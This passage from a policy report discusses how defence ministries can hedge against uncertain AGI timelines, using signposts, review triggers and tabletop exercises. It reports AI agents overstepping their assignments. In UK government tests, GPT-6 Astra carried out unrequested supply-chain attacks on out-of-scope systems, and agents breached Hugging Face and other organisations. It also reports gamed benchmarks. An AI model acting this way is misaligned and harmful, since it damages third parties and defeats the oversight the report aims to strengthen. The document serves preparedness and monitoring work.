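The strategies conflict less than a reader might expect from their titles. A ministry could write plans for the worst case, spend its money mainly on resilience, buy equipment in small, adaptable batches and train its units on today's AI. The main conflict would be over staff, because the same engineers could be needed to introduce AI tools and to protect networks.

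The case for adoption also doesn't depend on AGI being far away, because units that have used AI for years would probably find it easier to absorb AGI. But adoption would do little to help a ministry that is attacked with AGI before it has access to AGI itself. Adoption also gives attackers more AI systems to interfere with, so a ministry that adopts quickly needs more cyber defence.

### How much to spend on an early arrival

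Toby Ord thinks a wide range of possible arrival dates calls for a broad portfolio of measures. In his Forethought essay, he strongly recommends that governments do more to hedge against transformative AI coming soon, when they would be least prepared. But he thinks people who already work full time on AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than hedging, and so neglecting work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field.

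Ord also argues that plans for later arrival dates should differ from plans for earlier ones. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, other companies may be in the lead, China may have built its own chip industry in response to export controls, and it may have invaded Taiwan. A ministry that tailors its long-term plans to today's leading company and alliances could be wasting money.

Critics of the essay accept most of this but still think most people should concentrate on early dates. This is mainly because work done for an early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes late, whereas work that takes ten years to produce results is useless if AGI comes in two. Sarma and colleagues seem to agree at least partly, since they note that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also help in easier ones.

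A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that one measure is worth 10 if AGI arrives early and keeps a share *k* of that value otherwise. A slower measure is worth *L* if AGI doesn't arrive early, and nothing if it does. With a 25% chance of an early arrival, the slower measure is better if

$$0.75\,L > 10\,(0.25 + 0.75\,k)$$

If half the value carries over, *L* has to be more than 8.3. If none does, 3.3 is enough.

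Defence measures vary a lot in how much of their value carries over to a later arrival date. Replacing insecure software in 2027 would still have some value in 2040 if the ministry kept it up to date. An emergency contract with one AI company might have none. Some work done for an early date could even do harm if transformative AI arrives later. Another reader of Ord's essay objected that AI companies have used the belief that AGI is near to justify building it themselves, which pushes the technology forward.

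Ministries also differ from the people Ord was criticising because their portfolios already favour late arrival, even before they consider AI. Armed forces spend heavily on ships, aircraft and training that take a decade or more to deliver their benefits. Most ministries should probably spend their next AGI money on measures that would work within two years, without cancelling the long-term research.

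### Does hedging feed an arms race?

Preparations that a ministry sees as insurance could look to a rival like an attempt to win. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this the security dilemma, in which each side arms because it can't tell whether the other's preparations are defensive, and both end up less safe. Sarah Kreps argues in her paper for the Perry World House collection that AI makes the dilemma worse because data and code, unlike missiles, can't be counted by satellite.

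Formal models give some support to the worry. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the simplest version they sabotage each other. That version has only one round, so neither side can reward or punish the other later, whereas real governments deal with each other for decades.

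An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the greatest danger was believing in a race, rather than falling behind in one, because that belief would lead every country to deploy unsafe AI. Miles Brundage thinks this is already happening between companies. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that lets them relax safeguards if competitors do. Companies sometimes used to hold a finished model back for months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. According to Lawfare, members of Congress also often cite competition with China as a reason to regulate AI companies lightly.

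Kreps thinks states are most likely to miscalculate during the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows what anyone else has. She therefore disagrees that speed is the main danger. Faster development could be safer, as long as the main governments can observe one another's progress through published test results or the amount of computing power in use. AGI might also help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their actions.

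Her argument depends heavily on that transparency, and she admits that a state that is transparent while its rival is secretive may lose out. She also suggests open models so that others can check progress, but these would worsen the problem of empowered non-experts.

The two papers also assume very different dates. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, between 2040 and 2055. Brundage expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. So a planner could accept both arguments, and worry about hasty testing if AI arrives early and a long period of suspicion if it arrives late. Faster development would be a poor remedy in the early scenario, because the ambiguous period would already be short.

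The arms-race objection is serious for a crash programme but much weaker for backup communications or testing, which give a rival little reason to hurry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes a similar distinction, recommending restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack a rival's AI projects. RAND argued in July 2026 that resilience could even be a competitive advantage if damaging AI incidents become more common, because a resilient country would be disrupted less than its rivals.

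A ministry can also make its hedges easier to recognise as defensive. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. They think companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from large markets. Armed forces would be harder to persuade, because they often want to hide from rivals what their systems are.

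### If the leading models are foreign

Europe's position is different because it has no leading AI company of its own. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 2030 to 2040 window in the first section, estimates that European models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. If time horizons double every four months, that lag is one and a half to three doublings, so a European model would manage tasks between a third and an eighth as long as those the American and Chinese models can manage.

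A national crash programme would achieve little for a European ministry, because Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75% in the United States. Even if an American company sold its AGI to Europe on the first day, American users could run far more copies of it.

The greater danger for Europe is losing access to foreign models. A supplier might hold back its best model for safety reasons, or the supplier's government might keep the model for its own forces. A ministry could prepare a fallback, such as a weaker model on its own computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing access in a crisis would do damage worth €100 million without the fallback and €40 million with it. If the fallback costs €3 million, it is worth having whenever the chance of losing access is above 5%. For a ministry that depends on foreign models, such a fallback belongs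 in the robust core.

Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order an AGI preparedness report that would set out what Europe can buy from partners and what it must control. They warn that investing too early could be as much of a mistake as failing to secure access. They don't offer a list of purchases, but for defence, a reasonable first guess is to buy the most capable models abroad under contracts with several suppliers, and to keep evaluation, sensitive data and a fallback model under European control.

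The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which in theory could help Europe negotiate access to foreign models. Negele and colleagues think geopolitical sensitivities limit how far Europe can use this advantage. Many decisions on defence and intelligence also remain with national governments, and the EU's need for consensus slows its response to a crisis. European ministries would therefore benefit from agreeing on terms of access before they need them.

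## Setting signposts and rehearsing decisions

A ministry that buys the robust core first can put off most contingent measures until it knows more about when AGI will arrive. Its planners then have to decide in advance what to watch for. A signpost is an observable development that shows which scenario is becoming more likely. A trigger is a signpost that the ministry has already tied to a review or a decision.

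### What makes a signpost useful

Many impressive AI results make poor signposts because they would probably happen whether AGI was two years away or fifteen. Suppose a planner gives the early scenario (AGI by the end of 2028) a 25% chance, and then a hard new benchmark saturates. If the planner thought this 95% likely in the early scenario and 85% likely in the others, the chance of the early scenario rises only to 27%. A better signpost would be an AI company automating most of its research by the end of 2027, if the planner thought this 80% likely in the early scenario and 20% likely otherwise. The chance of the early scenario would rise from 25% to 57% if this happened and fall to 8% if it didn't. These probabilities are invented, but planners can do the same calculation for any proposed signpost.

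Sarma and colleagues trust computing power and investment more than most signals. But both would keep growing whether AGI was due in 2028 or 2032, so planners can't use them to tell those dates apart. They are more useful for detecting a slowdown, because spending would probably fall if present methods stalled.

Companies can also game a signpost. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score. That doesn't prove OpenAI misused its access, but a ministry should prefer tests whose questions no developer has seen.

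The ministry must be able to observe the signpost, or have a reliable source that can, and early enough for the measure it serves. Let *E* be the level of capability by which the measure has to work, *L* the measure's lead time, *r* the time that reporting and deciding take, and *d* the capability's doubling time. The ministry should start when the capability reaches

$$T = E \times 2^{-(L+r)/d}$$

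Suppose a ministry wants better network defences before AI can carry out attacks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Assume that reporting and deciding take four months, and that the length of attack AI can manage doubles every four months. If the defences take a year to build, the ministry needs 16 months of warning, or four doublings, and should start when AI can manage attacks that take a person two and a half hours. For a measure that takes four years, it should have started when AI could manage only attacks that take a person about 18 seconds. In Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief gave three to five years as the usual wait for new computing infrastructure. No signpost can give enough warning for a project that slow, so the ministry has to decide without one.

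### RAND's five indicators in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues propose tracking five domains and describe where each stood in early 2026. Much of that description is already out of date.

| Domain | Early 2026, according to RAND | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | expert level on some tests, well below it on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | almost perfect on FrontierMath's hardest section |
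| Automation of AI research | large gains in productivity, with people directing the research | AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and people still set priorities |
| Economic use | some workers more productive, no effect in national statistics | more firms use AI, but most still report no effect on profit |
| Investment in computing | the largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | four American companies plan about $725 billion of capital spending this year |
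| Sensitive capabilities | broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | agents have broken into a real company, and OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyber |

The first row was arguably out of date when RAND published it, since another chapter gives a score of roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2 as of 20 February. Scores on tests like this are now weak evidence of which scenario is more likely, because both sides of the dispute over current methods expected them to rise.

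The investment figure, from Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, is 77% higher than the year before, which shows that no general retreat from AI had begun. It covers everything the four companies build, so it can't be used to update RAND's figure for the cost of a single training run.

Sensitive capabilities changed most, and the change was clearer in cyber operations than in biology. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

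RAND's list has no row for scientific progress in particular military fields. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Navies would then see a century of progress in a decade, while the United States was still building submarines whose value depends on staying hidden. A ministry with such submarines would want a signpost for sensing research, regardless of whether or when AGI arrived.

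### Triggers and trip wires

Sarma and colleagues want governments to set concrete triggers for reassessment. For example, they say planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Later in their report, they warn against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts disagree about what a threshold means once AI crosses it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

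One could draw the opposite lesson from the same history, that the milestones may have changed little because no government had committed in advance to act on them. Officials who have promised only to keep assessing the situation can easily find a reason to wait.

Which side is right depends largely on what a false alarm would cost. Suppose a crossed threshold signals a real threat 40% of the time, and acting at once instead of after a month's review saves €5 million when the threat is real. Acting at once then saves an average of €2 million per alarm. If a false alarm costs €1 million, the expected waste is only €600,000 and an automatic response makes sense. If a false alarm costs €10 million, the expected waste is €6 million and the ministry should hold the review first. The ministry could therefore call in extra cyber staff automatically, but it should hold a review before cancelling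 a warship.

For expensive measures, a reasonable compromise is a trigger that forces a review. When AI crosses the threshold, a named official has to hold the review within a fixed number of days and choose from options that staff have already costed. The options can include doing nothing, but the official has to give written reasons for choosing it. The review should also be due by a set date, so that it happens even if nobody reports that AI has crossed the threshold.

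If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads keeps rising as fast as it did between February and August, it will reach half in about February 2027. Anthropic is only one company, and "led" may be a looser standard than "substantially automated", but a ministry that adopts the threshold in RAND's second example should already be preparing the options.

### Cyber capability in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. On the institute's own cyber tasks, the newest models were ahead of the trend since 2024.

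The institute also has a simulated network on which a full attack takes 32 steps. The number of steps a model completes is a better early warning than the number of full attacks. If a model has the same chance of success at each step and can't retry, its chance of completing the whole attack is the per-step chance raised to the power of 32. A model with a 90% chance at each step finishes 3% of the time, which rises to 19% at 95% per step and 52% at 98%. A ministry that waited for regular full attacks would see little sign of progress until the model was nearly able to do them.

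OpenAI's own ratings rose quickly too. On 5 February, OpenAI treated a model as High risk in cyber for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. About seven months later, on 1 September, it gave GPT-6 Astra the next rating up, Critical. A one-year software project begun on 5 February would still have been about five months from delivery.

Later that month, the institute reported on pre-release tests of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the target relies on) against systems outside its assignment (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the test also measured what the model tends to do. A ministry should record this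 separately from what the model can do.

| Result in 2026 | What it should have started |
|---|---|
| First High rating (February) | a list of exposed systems, and any defensive project that takes about a year |
| Cyber tasks ahead of trend (May) | a request for money outside the normal budget, and a new calculation of every threshold |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | limits on what the ministry's own AI agents can reach |
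| First Critical rating (September) | emergency patching, extra shifts, and disconnection of systems that nobody can secure |
| Unrequested supply-chain attacks (September) | checks on software suppliers, and tests of how AI agents behave unsupervised |

The Critical rating is OpenAI's own judgement, the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the full capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The rating therefore doesn't mean that criminals in general had such a tool in September, and the ministry's next signpost should be the same ability in a model that anyone can download.

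### Seeing inside the laboratories

Public tests lag behind the most capable models because companies use and study a model before they release it, and may never release it. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one and time horizons double every four months, the public model's time horizon is about a third as long as the internal model's.

Government evaluators can narrow this gap if companies let them test models early. Even then, the public may hear late, as it did with Astra, when news of the institute's results came 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. The Pentagon is not well placed to run such tests itself. In May it raised the number of companies cleared to supply leading AI models for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI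 and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Its strategy calls for putting new models into service within 30 days of release. Yet Congress gave it until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*. By then, less than a year of the early scenario would be left.

Evaluators embedded in the companies could see much more. After Anthropic committed to them in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. These evaluators could report how much research AI does, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant early sign of a rapid jump in capability. A company may worry that being the only one to publish this figure would help competitors or attract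 regulators, so Sarma and colleagues suggest industry-wide commitments or sharing arranged by governments. But if companies can redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's, a ministry will have to take the evaluators' conclusions largely on trust.

Incident reports describe real events, but they can come late. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems within days, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. Detailed reports followed on 26 August. Anthropic took longer, disclosing at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A ministry that relied on such reports could have been three months behind, almost a full doubling time.

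Intelligence may be the only way to learn about a rival state's secret projects. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes a March letter asking the US defence secretary how well the United States could detect hidden data centres in China. The letter suggests watching electricity, cooling, chip flows and site layouts, and asks how China might disguise them. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took charge of White House AI policy in October. That may bring intelligence to decision-makers faster, but it also makes one person responsible for assessing the threat and shaping policy.

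Better information may not be enough. One expert told Pruet and colleagues in an interview, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Exercises are one way to close the belief gap.

### The Day After exercises

RAND first used its "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation. In 1995 it ran a version on information warfare six times with senior people from government and industry, revising it between runs, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the AGI version, participants play the US cabinet officials who advise the president on national security. Someone playing the national security advisor leads the meeting, staff present courses of action, and the group has to recommend one. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* claims to have run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. Rich Girven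 of RAND says the purpose is to be prepared rather than to predict what will happen.

Predd and colleagues report on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a threshold it claims is AGI.

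Participants found that they had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's technical claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether being first would give a lasting advantage. Many favoured investment, looser energy rules and giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those most afraid of falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing.

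Participants in the other exercises asked for different things. In four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise about a cyber attack by rogue AI agents, Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists the capabilities proposed for a biological threat, including proliferation monitoring, better biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

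These results are weak evidence about what would work. RAND chose the crises, and participants told of a biological threat will naturally ask for biological surveillance. Every run of Two Moonshots also begins with an intelligence report that might never arrive in reality. The finding that a company's claims are hard to check is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the details of the scenario and real governments already face this problem.

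A ministry can use the same format to test its own triggers. It could give senior officials an ambiguous report that AI has crossed a threshold, have the company dispute it, and set a deadline for the decision. Staff would record how long the decision took, which facts were missing and whether anyone had the legal power to act. If the group can't decide within two weeks during an exercise, a plan that allows 14 days for review is unrealistic.

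### Who is responsible

Signposts need an owner, because groups without a clear duty to meet tend to stop meeting. GAO found that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Officials blamed other priorities. The council still had no charter setting how often it should meet, and the division that runs it had filled only three of its ten posts. Naming an office as the owner is not enough, because its name can change. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office, though it said the mission was unchanged (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). A signpost sheet should name a post and a deputy, and staff should update it after every reorganisation.

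The obvious body to take charge of signposts in the United States is the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Congress required the Pentagon to set it up by 1 April 2026. The requirement is in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. It has to analyse the path towards AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. Its strategy must include measurable goals to guide budgets, and these could easily include signposts. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part for the public.

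It is unclear whether the committee exists. According to Basumallik and colleagues, no public material showed as of 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, but Stanley, whose post carries a seat on the committee, didn't mention it in his May testimony. The law gives the committee no staff or money of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy members will delegate the work to subordinates who write a report to satisfy Congress. The committee also expires on 31 December 2027, a year before the early scenario ends. A ministry that copies the idea should give its committee a small permanent staff and no end date before 2029.

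### A signpost sheet

The thresholds in the sheet below are proposals for the hypothetical ministry from the section on scenarios. The one for long tasks starts from Ramez Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents. By the end of June 2027, that horizon would be about two hours if it doubled every 89 days, 70 minutes at 122 days and 40 minutes at 196 days. Reaching two hours by then would fit the fastest of the three trends. The sheet also includes an investment entry that would suggest a late arrival, so that the ministry doesn't look only for evidence that AGI is near.

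| Signpost | Source | Threshold | Review date | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run cyber attacks | government evaluators | a model that anyone can download completes the 32-step attack | 14 days after crossing, or 31 March 2027 at the latest | head of cyber defence | whether to disconnect or replace the weakest networks with emergency money |
| Automated AI research | company figures, checked by embedded evaluators | AI leads half the research at one leading developer | 14 days after crossing, or 28 February 2027 at the latest | chief scientist | whether to adopt the plan for the early scenario |
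| Long tasks in real work | OpenAI's published success rates | 80% success on two-hour tasks | 30 June 2027 | head of capability planning | whether to start the one-year measures the ministry had postponed |
| Falling investment | company accounts | the four largest spenders together plan to spend less than the year before | 31 March 2027, then yearly | finance director | whether to delay purchases that depend on much better AI |
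| Secret foreign programme | defence intelligence | analysts think it likely that a rival is training a leading model at a hidden site | 7 days after the assessment, and every three months from January 2027 | head of defence intelligence | whether to warn allies and tighten security around national AI projects |
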